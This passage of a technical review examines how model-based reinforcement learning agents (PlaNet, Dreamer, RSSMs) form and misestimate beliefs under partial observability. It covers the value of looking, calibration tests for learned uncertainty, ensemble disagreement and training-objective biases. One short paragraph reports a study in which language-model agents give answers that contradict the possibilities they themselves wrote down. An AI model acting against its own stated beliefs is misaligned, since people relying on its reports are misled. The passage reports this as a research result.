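PlaNet can miss the value of a look even if its world model is perfect. It compares fixed sequences of actions, which is called open-loop planning, and no fixed sequence can express "look, then open the door with the prize". The nearest options are "look, then open left" and "look, then open right". Each earns −1 on average, while opening a door at once earns 0. For a choice of two actions in a row, with an observation o between them and a total return R, the difference is where the second maximum stands:

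Fixed sequence: max over a₁, a₂ of E_o[ R ]

Plan that can react: max over a₁ of E_o[ max over a₂ of R ]

PlaNet replans after every real step, so it can use information that happens to arrive, but it gives no credit for seeking information out. If a planner scores each action sequence from a single random rollout, the comparison is distorted further, because many of the sequences that open a door immediately will draw +10 by chance and beat every sequence that looks first.

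The table compares the scores at even odds, again with the option of waiting at a cost of 0.5.

| How the agent scores actions | Open now | Look first | Wait first | What it does | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, able to react | 0 | 9 | 8.5 | looks, then opens | 9 |
| QMDP | 0 | 9 | 9.5 | keeps waiting | −0.5 per step |
| Leaked sample | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | opens | 0 |
| Fixed sequences | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | opens | 0 |

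Dreamer's actor can react within a rollout, but the rollout lasts only about fifteen steps. If the agent can look now but won't reach the doors until forty steps later, the only effect of looking within the rollout is a reward of −1. The benefit has to come through the critic, which, leaving discounting aside, would have to assign a value 10 higher to a state in which the memory holds the prize's position than to one in which it doesn't.

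The critic can learn this in stages. Rollouts that start near the doors train the actor to open the door where it saw the prize, and they train the critic to assign a higher value to states in which the agent has seen the prize. Rollouts that start earlier end in those states, so the value spreads backwards about fifteen steps at a time.

This chain can break in several places. Rollouts start from stored experience, so the agent must have looked by chance in some of its real episodes. Until the actor learns to use what it saw, the critic correctly assigns no value to looking. The model must also still hold the fact when the rollout ends, which is one reason to add an explicit memory to imagination. In the driving experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the signal for an obstacle had already weakened after fifteen imagined steps. These points follow from how the algorithm works, and the driving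 result is the only measurement that supports them.

### Hiding from the imagined actor what the real one cannot see

One remedy for the leak is to give the actor the same information in imagination as it will have in reality. Hu, Springer and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning*, do this in an agent called Scaffolder. They train one world model with extra sensors and another with only the sensors that the robot will keep. An imagined step then works as follows:

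1. The model with extra sensors predicts the next state.
2. A decoder turns that state into the observation that the robot's own sensors would return.
3. The encoder of the other model infers the actor's state from this observation.

In the two-door example, the privileged state would contain the prize's position, but the decoded observation would show two closed doors until the actor looked. Looking would again be worth 9 against 0. Scaffolder's critic takes both states as input, because it would be biased if it took only the privileged one.

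In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a block by touch alone. Scaffolder learned to search in a spiral until it touched the block. An agent that partly imitated a sighted teacher failed, because the teacher can go straight to the block and never needs to search. Across ten simulated tasks, Scaffolder closed 79% of the gap between a Dreamer agent that never had the extra sensors and one that still had them during testing.

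The spiral is good evidence that an agent can learn to look by training in imagination, but it doesn't show that step 3 was responsible. When Hu and colleagues removed Scaffolder's components one at a time, blind picking turned out to depend most on a sighted policy that helped collect the training data. That policy could find the block easily, so it added many useful episodes to the stored experience. This fits the point about late rewards, since an actor cannot learn the value of information from events missing from its stored experience.

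*PIGDreamer* (2025) divides the information in a similar way. During imagination, its actor uses partial observations, while its critics receive privileged information. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) applies the idea to two-player games. One central model learns from both players' private observations, but each imagined actor receives only a summary of its own decoded observations and past actions.

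The actor then has only the information in the decoded observations. In Leduc poker, a small card game, the central model could not properly distinguish the possible deals. With its default settings, the agent did worse than the same learning method without a world model.

Running two world models also slows training. Lambrechts and colleagues found that Scaffolder took roughly 80% to 120% longer to train than ordinary Dreamer, while their own design took about 20% longer.

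### Giving the actor more than one sample

Averaging over many latents can also remove the leak, depending on what the agent averages. If it averages its action probabilities, it still opens a random door, because it would choose the left door for half the latents and the right door for the other half. If it averages the value of each action before choosing, each door scores 0 and looking scores 9, so it looks. But averaging values is the QMDP rule, and an agent that follows it will wait rather than look whenever waiting has a smaller penalty.

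To improve exploration, Zhang and colleagues average over latents in both the actor and the critic, although their agent still draws each action from a single latent. On continuous control tasks, including some with partial observations, the agent learned from less experience than competing methods did. These results do not show whether it would give up immediate reward to make an observation.

Acting on one sample wastes evidence even without a leak. Suppose the agent hears a sound that is 85% reliable, samples a door from the correct belief, and opens it. It opens the right door with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, for an average reward of 4.9. Always opening the more likely door would earn an average of 7. The agent avoids this loss if its latent records what the agent heard ("a sound from the left") instead of a guess at the hidden state ("the prize is on the left").

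*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection to an earlier agent, FORBES. FORBES represents its belief with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, but its policy receives only a single sample from that belief. In the paper's own agent, the policy receives the numbers that specify the whole flow.

Avalos and colleagues give their agent access to the true states during training, and it uses them to learn a latent model of the environment. A separate network then learns to reproduce the Bayes update under that model. Training the policy cannot change this network, so optimizing for reward cannot distort the belief. Avalos and colleagues also prove that the average gap between the returns in the latent model and in the real environment is at most a weighted sum of the errors in rewards, transitions,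 observations and beliefs, divided by 1 − γ.

They compared the agent with an ordinary recurrent policy and with DVRL, which represents its belief as a set of weighted guesses called particles. In a card task that requires the agent to name the suit it saw eight steps earlier, only their agent showed that it could remember that far back. When they hid the velocities in a pole-balancing task, the recurrent policy learned faster, but their agent eventually caught up. The policy learned from real episodes, so these results are evidence about the quality of the belief, not about imagination. The tasks tested memory, hidden features and noise, but not whether the agent would give up reward to gather information.

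A less demanding option is to give the policy an explicit measure of its uncertainty. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested this on a task much like the two doors with unreliable looks. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and every observation shows the label plus noise. The amount of noise differs between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent loses 0.05 each time it waits for another observation, gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one.

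| Policy | Return with familiar noise | Return with heavier noise than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Running mean and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

The differences between the last two rows are within the margins of error from three training runs. None of these policies used a world model. Xiao also trained the mean and uncertainty to match the correct values from the simulator, but this reduced the return under heavier noise to 0.634. A separate uncertainty term seems to add little when the recurrent summary can already encode how strong the evidence is.

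### More inference, or a reward for information

Benfeghoul and colleagues leave DreamerV3's policy unchanged and spend more computation estimating the current state. Before each action, their method imagines a few futures and adjusts h by gradient steps, without changing the network's weights. One version reduces the expected information gain along these futures, measured as the KL divergence between what the encoder would infer from an imagined observation and what the prior predicted. The method improved performance in 3D navigation tasks. Imagining further ahead increased the improvement under partial observability, but not in an Atari game that shows the whole state.

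The method reduces this quantity to find a state estimate that fits the model's own predictions, whereas an agent that seeks information would try to increase it. At the two doors, the method could reduce it by pushing an even belief towards certainty. A penalty keeps the new latent distribution close to the original, but it does not apply to the first nat of change. One nat is enough to move a belief from 0.50 to 0.96, past the point where the agent stops looking. This calculation assumes that the posterior's spread represents the agent's uncertainty. The navigation experiments did not test for this effect.

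*Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (Malekzadeh and Plataniotis, 2022) adds a reward for information. Active inference, a theory of decision-making, scores a fixed plan by its expected reward plus the information it should provide about the hidden state. The paper extends this score to policies that choose each action from the current belief. On simulated robots with partial and noisy observations, the resulting agent learned faster and reached higher returns than existing methods.

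Such a bonus can make even an open-loop planner look. At even odds, a perfect look provides 0.69 nats, so the bonus has to exceed 1.44 per nat to outweigh the penalty of 1. The look provides the same information whether the reward for the right door is 10 or 0.1, so a bonus large enough to make the agent look when the reward is 10 also makes it look needlessly when the reward is 0.1.

If the agent's belief is wrong, a bonus computed from it will be wrong too. Suppose the evidence supports 0.50 but the filter returns 0.97. The agent then expects 0.13 nats from a look instead of 0.69. It already undervalues the look at 0.6, so even an agent that can react would need a bonus of about 3 per nat before it looked. With a leaked sample, the model predicts the result of the look with certainty, so the expected information is zero and no bonus per nat is large enough to make the agent look. An underconfident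 filter overstates the information and encourages still more needless looks. If the agent measures information gain over the whole latent state, an unpredictable pattern on the wall behind the door can produce as large a bonus as the position of the prize.

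## Checking the reported uncertainty against the truth

A bonus or policy input based on the agent's uncertainty helps only if that uncertainty is accurate. Testing the uncertainty requires the true hidden state, which a simulator can supply. It also requires the probability the agent assigns to that state, which is harder to get because an RSSM doesn't output it directly.

### Comparing with an exact filter

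In a small environment, a tester can write down T and O, run the exact filter beside the agent, and compare the two beliefs after every step. Only this test shows what the agent should have believed in a particular episode. Without the exact filter, the tester knows only where the prize was, and that doesn't show whether the agent's belief was correct, because a correct belief of 0.80 favours the wrong door one time in five.

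The two doors with 85% reliable looks make a good test because every look shifts the log odds of the exact filter's belief p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount, 1.73 up or down. If the agent's filter is correct, plotting its log odds against the exact ones gives a line with a slope of 1. The slope is 2 if the filter counts every look twice, 0.5 if it gives each look half its weight, zero if the model has collapsed, and negative if the model confuses left with right.

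In *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025) test a model with one network that predicts how an action changes the belief and another that corrects the belief after an observation. They start with a small discrete problem, where they can compute the true beliefs to compare against, and then move to a continuous problem where the true beliefs cannot be computed.

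When the exact filter cannot be computed, a particle filter with many particles can approximate it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used the exact belief in a T-shaped maze and a particle filter in a continuous hill-walking task. Their agents were recurrent Q-learners with no world model. During training, the mutual information between the agents' memory and the belief about task-relevant variables increased, and architectures with higher mutual information achieved higher returns. However, mutual information does not measure calibration, because a filter that doubles all its log odds has the same mutual information with the exact belief as a correct filter does.

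Networks that only predict sequences can also encode the exact belief. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), a linear probe recovered it from a transformer trained to predict the next symbol of a process with three hidden states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other, and the probe explained at least 99.2% of the variance in the beliefs about each. These results show that a network can learn to filter by learning to predict. They don't show that an RSSM has learned to filter, because these networks did not choose actions to earn reward.

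### Scoring probabilities on held-out episodes

In larger environments, nobody can compute the correct belief, but the simulator still records the hidden quantity. The tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a statement about the hidden state, such as "the prize is on the left". In Memory Maze, it could be about the layout of the maze.
2. At a fixed moment in each of many episodes that the model has not trained on, obtain the agent's probability for the statement.
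3. Group the episodes by that probability, and compare each group's average probability with how often the statement was true.

Plotting the comparison gives a reliability curve, which lies on the diagonal if the filter is calibrated. If the prize is on each side equally often, a filter that ignores the evidence and always returns 0.50 also lies on the diagonal, so the tester needs a score that rewards the use of evidence as well. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The log score used here is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the filter gave to what turned out to be true. Lower is better for both scores, and both are lowest on average when the filter returns exactly the probability the evidence supports.

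The table shows the expected scores when the evidence supports 0.80.

| Filter returns | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.97 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The overconfident filter does better than the one that ignores the evidence on the Brier score but worse on the log score, because the log score penalises confident mistakes heavily. When looking is perfectly accurate and carries a penalty of 1, the log score ranks the two filters correctly. An agent that ignores the evidence has a belief of 0.50, so it looks and earns 9, while an overconfident agent with a belief of 0.97 opens a door and earns 6.

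The tester should also examine the reliability curve separately around 0.95, where the agent stops looking. Measuring a frequency there with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 475 episodes near that value. Steps from the same episode don't count as separate samples because they share the same hidden state. For a similar reason, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) counts only non-overlapping trajectories as separate evidence.

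If a look reveals the hidden state, the tester doesn't need a probe. The tester samples many of the model's predictions of what a look would show, and the share with the prize on the left is the agent's probability that it is there. The tester then makes the agent look and records the result. This also works on a real robot with no simulator. The tester has to force the looks because an overconfident agent skips the ones that would expose its error.

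### Continuous states

For a quantity such as position, a filter usually reports a best estimate and a variance. The normalised squared error is the squared error of the estimate divided by the reported variance. Its average over many episodes should be 1. Suppose the filter reports a variance of 0.1 but its errors have a variance of 1. The average is then 1/0.1, or 10, so the filter is overconfident, and its reported standard deviation is about a third of what it should be. If the two variances are swapped, the average is 0.1 and the filter is underconfident.

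With d dimensions, an error vector e and a reported covariance matrix P, the measure is

eᵀP⁻¹e / d

*An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) divides by d, but many engineers do not, so their correct average is d. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), the average for a drone-tracking filter was 23.29 when it should have been 4. No single setting for the measurement noise made the filter consistent, because its errors were correlated and included more extreme values than it assumed.

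An average of 10 can also indicate mistracking. If the reported variance and the variance of the errors are both 1, but the estimate is on average 3 units too far to the left, the average is again 10. The tester should therefore also check whether the errors average zero. An average of 1 can also hide problems, such as when half the episodes average 0.1 and the other half 1.9.

Learned uncertainty can do well on this test. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) describes a motion filter that learns how uncertain to be about the velocity of each contact point. On 100 dance motions, its normalised errors were closer to the expected range than those of versions that only classify each point as touching or not, although it was not trained for this.

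A related test needs no ground truth. It divides the squared difference between the predicted and actual measurements by the predicted variance. This checks the belief only where the belief affects the next observation. When an agent faces two closed doors with a prize behind one, every belief about the prize's location predicts the same image, so the test cannot distinguish a good belief from a bad one until the agent looks behind a door.

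### Checking the whole posterior

An average can be right while the shape of the distribution is wrong. Simulation-based calibration checks the shape. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give the procedure:

1. Draw a true state from the prior and simulate the observations it would produce.
2. Run the inference method on those observations and draw L samples from its posterior.
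3. Count how many samples are below the true value. This is its rank, from 0 to L.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posteriors are correct, the true value is equally likely to take any rank among the samples, so the histogram is flat. If they are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the samples, so the histogram is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and biased ones produce a slope. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) aims to correct the intervals as well as check them.

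The standard version of simulation-based calibration cannot detect posterior collapse, because a method can pass by ignoring the data and returning the prior. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) point out this problem and suggest ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the state, preferably the likelihood of the data. They also break ties at random, so the test works for discrete states.

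Suppose a collapsed model at the two doors has just heard an 85% reliable sound. If the tester ranks "the prize is on the left", the histogram is flat, because this is true in half the episodes and half the samples. If the tester ranks "the prize is on the side the sound came from", this is true in 85% of episodes but only half the samples. About 85% of the ranks therefore fall in the upper half of the histogram, which reveals the collapse.

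For an RSSM, the simulated data can come from the world model itself. The tester draws a latent from the prior, decodes it into an observation, runs the encoder on that observation, and ranks the original latent among samples from the posterior. This test needs no true states from the environment. It checks whether the encoder inverts the model correctly, but not whether the model's transitions match the environment. An RSSM that passes this test but fails with episodes from the real simulator probably has a wrong model rather than a poor encoder. The decoded observation must include the noise that the training loss assumes. The encoder may never have received such images, so a failure is harder to interpret than a pass.

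### What a probe measures

A probe can be well calibrated even when the agent is not. Suppose the filter stores a probability of 0.97 whenever the evidence supports 0.80. A probe trained on the prize's true position learns to output 0.80 for that state, so its reliability curve is perfect. The probe measures the information in the state and corrects the agent's error, but the actor still receives a state that represents 0.97.

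The tester can recover the agent's own confidence by training the probe only on states just after a perfect look, when the latent should clearly encode "left" or "right". The tester then freezes the probe and applies it to many samples from an uncertain posterior. The fraction it classifies as "left" is the model's probability of "left", provided the model represents its uncertainty in the posterior's spread. If the uncertainty is in the transition noise, the tester should instead use the model's predictions of what a look would show.

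A single latent sample does not show the model's whole belief, even with a perfect probe. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested six ways of reading the current task variables from four DreamerV3 checkpoints. Only the posterior's logits, the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities, passed at every checkpoint. The sampled latent, the most likely latent, the memory h, and h joined to the sample all failed at every one. Estimating the distribution from as many as 1,024 samples did not fully close the gap. The memory h does not yet include the current observation, which makes its failure less surprising. A failed probe also does not prove the information is absent, because a more flexible probe might find it.

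*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) starts 500 DreamerV3 rollouts from the same inferred state and averages the predicted latent vectors at each step. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing the average prediction with what happened, but it is not a substitute for averaging probabilities. In the two-door example, the average of a "left" latent and a "right" latent may represent neither, so a calibration test should read each rollout separately and then count how many predict each outcome.

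A probe's own errors can make a well-calibrated filter look overconfident. If the filter's errors have a variance of 1, as it reports, and the probe adds independent errors with a variance of 0.5, the normalised squared error averages 1.5 instead of 1. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, therefore report the accuracy of the probe they use to convert latents into the position of a block that a robot pushes. The probe was off by about 2.3 pixels on replayed data, 4.8 when the model predicted one step ahead in live simulation, and 16.6 after fifty imagined steps. The median one-step error they were trying to measure was 7.9 pixels, so they compared matched pairs of episodes to cancel the probe's bias.

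The model may also fail to use information that a probe can read. Vakalis tested three copies of LeWorldModel, which learns from video, on a simulated running robot. A probe could read the robot's speed from the models' encoding of real images. But when the models predicted how a change in the motor commands would alter that speed five steps later, they were less accurate than assuming no effect.

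Editing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information in it. *Reading the Room* (2026) finds a direction in DreamerV3's memory that indicates when the model is confused, removes it, and measures whether later readings of confusion change. This tests whether the information affects the model's later states, but testing whether it affects behaviour also requires observing the agent's actions.

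An agent's choices may not follow even the beliefs it states. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), language-model agents write down which answers they still consider possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The simulator computes the exact posterior and uses it to mark each list as exact, too narrow or too wide. The agents still give answers that contradict their own lists.

### Uncertainty in long imagined rollouts

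The tests so far apply to beliefs that the agent updates with real observations. The agent receives no observations during imagination, and researchers usually measure uncertainty in that case by ensemble disagreement. They train several predictors on the same data from different starting weights and measure how much the predictions differ. The predictors tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty about the model.

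Berger and colleagues tested whether this signal tracks the error of a whole rollout in an RSSM. They trained agents from camera images on four simulated control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three different bodies), with five random seeds for each. They also trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state. They then collected 50-step rollouts and selected the starting states where these networks disagreed least, to represent familiar situations, and most, to represent unfamiliar ones.

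The trained policy acted inside the model's imagination from familiar and unfamiliar starts. A decoder turned the imagined states into body positions, and the simulator executed the same actions to show where the body would really have gone. Error grew over the rollout from both kinds of start. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starts, while it began high from unfamiliar ones and quickly fell to the familiar level.

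The likely reason is the drift towards familiar states, where the five predictors agree about the next step because each has learned from plenty of data. Their agreement shows only that the step is familiar, and the rollout may already be far from where the real robot would be. By contrast, when an ensemble predicted body positions directly on a similar task, its rollouts from unfamiliar starts became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

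The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards, while predictions restarted from real observations at every step were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions are those where the trained agent performs well, so a rollout that drifts into them predicts rewards that the real robot would not get.

The paper describes its evidence for drift as qualitative, since it rests on two-dimensional plots from the best run on each task. It gives no formal account of the mechanism, and its suggestion that drift comes from the way such models learn their latents is a hypothesis. The selection of starting states is another difficulty, because states chosen for unusually high disagreement would tend to show less of it a few steps later even without drift. This selection effect does not explain the result from familiar starting states, where disagreement stayed flat while error grew.

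Other world models show related failures, but not always the same one. Singh examined a released model of a four-legged robot; the model predicts joint positions and similar readings rather than images. Disagreement among the ensemble's members ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but was far too small. The true value fell within one reported standard deviation 4.6% of the time, when it should have done so 68% of the time. This was partly because the software fed the ensemble's average prediction back to every member, so their paths could not separate. When each member continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. Berger and colleagues' five networks also work from a single shared rollout, but nobody appears to have tried Singh's change on an RSSM.

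Multiplying the reported spread by a single constant doesn't correct it at every horizon, because the factor required in Singh's data was 6.6 after one step and 31 after a hundred. Using a separate factor for each horizon restored the 68% figure on the released model, but large errors were still too common, and results were mixed on episodes outside a model's training data.

Khan and Šiljak tested three predictors that work on features from a fixed image encoder. One step ahead, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position, but by the fifteenth imagined step the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, so they did not find the drift that Berger and colleagues describe. But it rose along with the error because both grow with time, and a counter of elapsed steps ranked the errors just as well. Any test of a rollout signal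 should include a comparison with such a counter.

When the simulated floor became slippery partway through an episode, the error in the predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A mid-episode change of lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level. The predictions depended little on how the block had moved between frames, so the new physics gave them no reason to diverge. These results come from one task and from predictors with only about 5% of the original model's training, although the released model also ignored the block's motion.

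Vakalis found a similar limit in five other predictors. The rank correlation between disagreement and later errors was 0.68 when actions came from a trained policy and about zero when they were random. These studies support using disagreement to rank one-step errors in familiar conditions, but not to estimate the size of the error after a long rollout.

### Exploration bonuses and penalties

Some agents receive a bonus when an ensemble's predictions disagree, which encourages them to explore what their model has not yet learned. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero and colleagues, 2025) adds the ensemble's average predicted reward to the variance of its predictions over an imagined rollout. The bonus slightly sped up learning in an Atari game and a ball-catching task, with two runs of each. If rollouts drift as Berger and colleagues describe, the bonus fades after the first steps, and the agent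 has too little incentive to visit places where its long-range predictions are worst.

Cautious agents use disagreement to avoid uncertain predictions instead of seeking them out. They subtract it from the predicted reward, cut a rollout short when it becomes too large, or reject the action. Suppose the penalty is 2 per step at an unfamiliar start, but falls to 0.2 after three steps because the rollout drifts. Over fifteen steps, the penalty totals 8.4 instead of 30. If the model also overestimates the reward by 1 per step, the rollout's total after the penalty is still 6.6 too high.

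The agent could not use even a perfect measure of disagreement to decide when to look for the prize. Suppose all five members have learned the two-door problem correctly. At even odds, each predicts that a look will show the prize on the left half the time and that opening either door earns 0 on average. Because they agree, the bonus for looking is zero, although the look is worth 10 before its penalty. A bonus for disagreement makes the agent look early in training, while the members are still learning what a look does. The bonus then disappears, even though the prize is placed anew every episode and the agent needs to look each time.

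Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members can make an overconfident agent look even less often. The agent already looks rarely, so its data contains few looks and the members disagree about what a look would show. The penalty for that disagreement then lowers the agent's estimate of the value of looking.

Khan and Šiljak suggest relying instead on the gap between a prediction and the observation that follows. On the slippery floor, this gap doubled while disagreement fell. An agent can use the gap to detect that the world has changed, but the gap is available only after the observation, so the agent cannot use it to decide whether to look.

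## Errors that the training objective builds in

Some errors in a learned belief come from too little data or too small a network. Others would remain with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, because the world model's training loss is lowest when the belief is wrong. In an RSSM, many of these errors arise because the encoder is designed to infer the latent only from past and present observations, as it must when the agent acts, while the loss also depends on how well that latent fits later ones.

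### One belief for many futures

Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the conditioning gap. Suppose the encoder has seen observations C, and the rest of the episode will bring further observations F. With both in hand, the right belief would be p(z | C, F). The encoder doesn't have F, so it must return one belief q(z | C) for all the futures that could follow. Training picks the q with the smallest average divergence from the better-informed beliefs:

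E_F[ KL( q(z | C) ‖ p(z | C, F) ) ]

The solution differs from the correct belief in where the logarithm stands:

Learned belief: q*(z) ∝ exp( E_F[ ln p(z | C, F) ] )

Correct belief: p(z | C) = E_F[ p(z | C, F) ]

The correct belief is the ordinary average, or mixture, of the beliefs the agent might hold later. The learned belief, q*, is their geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A state keeps some probability in the correct belief if at least one possible future supports it, but the learned belief gives it zero probability if even one possible future rules it out. A bigger network does not help, because q* is already the optimum of the training objective. The two beliefs agree only if the later observations would add no information about z beyond what is in C.

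In the two-door example, suppose the agent has heard one 85% reliable sound from the left, and each training episode continues with one more sound. The second sound agrees with the first with probability 0.745, raising the belief to 0.97. Otherwise, the belief falls to 0.50. The probability-weighted average of these beliefs is 0.85, which is the correct belief after one sound. The geometric average, which with two possible states means averaging the log odds, gives 0.93. It rises to 0.97 if two more sounds follow, and to 0.997 if five follow. The encoder's belief after the first sound is therefore more certain when more sounds follow in training. An agent that plans with a belief of 0.93 opens the door when it should listen again, and loses the same 0.71 as an agent that counts the first sound twice. This calculation assumes that the rest of the model is correct and that the latent represents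 the prize's position.

With a continuous latent, the learned belief can concentrate on a value that is unlikely whatever the agent later observes. Bayer and colleagues show this for a missing fact with two possible values, each of which leads to a different bell curve. Suppose a prize is 3 metres to the left or 3 metres to the right, and a later look would locate it with a standard deviation of half a metre. The correct belief has two peaks, one at each location. The encoder instead learns the geometric average of the two equally wide bell curves, which is a single bell curve of the same width, halfway between them. Its belief is therefore centred straight ahead, where the correct belief puts almost no probability.

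A perfect look has a different effect because each possible result rules out one door completely. If a latent specifies a door before the look, it incurs an infinite penalty when the look rules that door out. The model does better if the latent contains no information about the prize until the look and the transition noise represents the uncertainty, which preserves the value of looking. The narrowing is therefore a danger mainly when looks are informative but imperfect.

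### An observation that seems to tell nothing

Bayer and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand. The latent z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The observation x, given z, is normal with mean az and variance 0.1. Real observations have variance 1, so the correct model has a² = 0.9. The encoder must output its belief about z before it receives x, which makes this an extreme case.

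For a belief with mean 0 and variance s², the average lower bound is, up to a constant,

−5(1 + a²s²) − s²/2 + ½ ln s²

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = 1/(10a² + 1), which is also the variance of the belief after seeing x. At a² = 0.9 both variances are 0.1, while the correct belief before seeing x has variance 1. Bayer and colleagues print 100a² instead of 10a², which does not follow from their definitions, and wrongly conclude that the learned belief is much narrower than the belief after seeing x.

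The model's uncertainty is the same before and after the observation. An agent that measures information as the drop in entropy would calculate that x provides no information, although it provides ½ ln(1/0.1), or 1.15 nats. If the agent applied Bayes' rule to its narrow belief, it would expect 0.32 nats. If it waited for x and computed the KL divergence between its new belief and its old one, it would get 4.5 nats on average, because the new belief often lies outside the old one. For an exact filter, all these measures give 1.15 nats. Whether an information bonus makes such an agent look too little or too much depends on the formula used for the bonus.

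Training also adjusts a. Substituting the best s² into the bound gives −½ ln(10a² + 1) plus a constant, which is highest at a = 0. At that value the latent has no connection with the observation, which is called posterior collapse. Because this is the optimum, collapse can occur even when the optimisation works correctly. The bound is 1.15 nats higher for the collapsed model than for the correct one, even though the collapsed model fits real observations worse by 3.35 nats on average.

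### Where the gap matters

The gap nearly vanishes in environments where the previous latent already determines the next one, or where the current observation reveals the state. Bayer and colleagues suspect that popular control benchmarks, whose simulated physics is deterministic, are mostly of these kinds, which would explain why several earlier studies found little benefit in giving the encoder future observations.

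The two-door task does not qualify, even though the prize never moves. Nothing before the first latent determines where the prize is, and the closed doors don't reveal it. More generally, looking is useful when a later observation would reveal a lot about the present hidden state, and the gap is also large then. Tasks that reward information-seeking are therefore among the worst for training a filter this way. This is an inference from the theory, and Bayer and colleagues did not test it on an agent.

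Their experiments use three sets of recorded sequences. On handwritten digits that a model reads one row at a time, the bound on the log probability was −88.45 with an encoder that sees the whole image and −98.99 with one that sees only the rows so far. On drone flights, it was 2.41 with the full encoder and 2.13 with one that sees the past plus a preview of the first seven observations. On motorway traffic, it was −2.78 with the full encoder and −2.97 with the restricted one, and adding the seven-step preview closed the difference.

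A better-informed encoder tightens the bound even if the model is no better, so these figures alone don't show damage to the model. For the drones and the traffic, Bayer and colleagues therefore replaced the encoders with a particle filter to track the state, then compared what each model predicted next. The drone model trained with the fully informed encoder made predictions closer to the truth, and the traffic model trained on past observations alone predicted too narrow a range of futures.

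### Hamsters that turn into cats

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same restriction and find the opposite error in another part of the model. In their example, a box's owner says it holds a hamster, but a cat jumps out when the box opens. The owner probably lied, but an RSSM's training never revises the earlier belief in light of the later observation. The belief stays "hamster" for the first moment and "cat" for the second, so the transition model learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. It learns to treat the filter's other earlier errors as changes in the world too.

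One experiment compared the RSSM objective with an objective that uses smoothing, on a linear system with four state variables where the exact answer is known. The true transition noise had a variance of 0.01. The observation model was fixed at its true values, and the transition model was trained under each objective on 1,000 generated sequences of 50 steps, with ten random seeds. The RSSM objective learned a transition variance far above 0.01, and its error in the transition matrix was about ten times as large as the smoothing objective's. Its beliefs about the true states were also less accurate than the exact filter's. The smoothing objective recovered the correct noise whether an exact formula or a neural network did the inference, so the errors came from the RSSM objective and not from the network.

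The test leaves out the RSSM's deterministic memory h, which could reduce the problem. If h records "heard a sound from the left" separately from "saw the prize on the left", the model can predict a surprise after the first and none after the second without the prize having to move.

### Too narrow and too noisy at once

These two results are compatible, because they concern different distributions. The belief describes where things are now, and the transition describes how they change. A small extension of the Gaussian example produces both errors together. Let z stay the same for one step before x arrives, keep a² at 0.9, and let the model learn how much noise the step adds. The true amount is zero. If τ is the variance of the learned noise, the bound is highest when

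0.9τ + 0.1 = 1 + 0.9s² and 1/s² = 1 + 0.9/(0.9τ + 0.1)

The table gives the solution. Its last column is the information a planner would expect to gain from x if it applied Bayes' rule to the model's own belief and noise.

| | Variance of the belief | Variance of the transition noise | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Noise held at zero | 0.10 | 0 | 0.32 |
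| Noise learned | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.53 |

When the noise is fixed at zero, the belief is forced to be narrow, and the look appears to provide about a quarter of the information it really does. When the model can learn the noise, the belief widens but is still too narrow, and the learned noise is far above its true value. The model then overestimates the information from the look by a third, because it predicts that the look will reveal a change that never happens. This derivation covers one simple system, but it explains how a tester could find both an overconfident belief and overestimated randomness in the same model.

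If training can also adjust how strongly the new latent depends on the old one, the optimum is no dependence at all. This does no harm here, because the old latent held no evidence. If the agent had already seen something useful, removing this dependence would lose that information unless the memory h also stored it.

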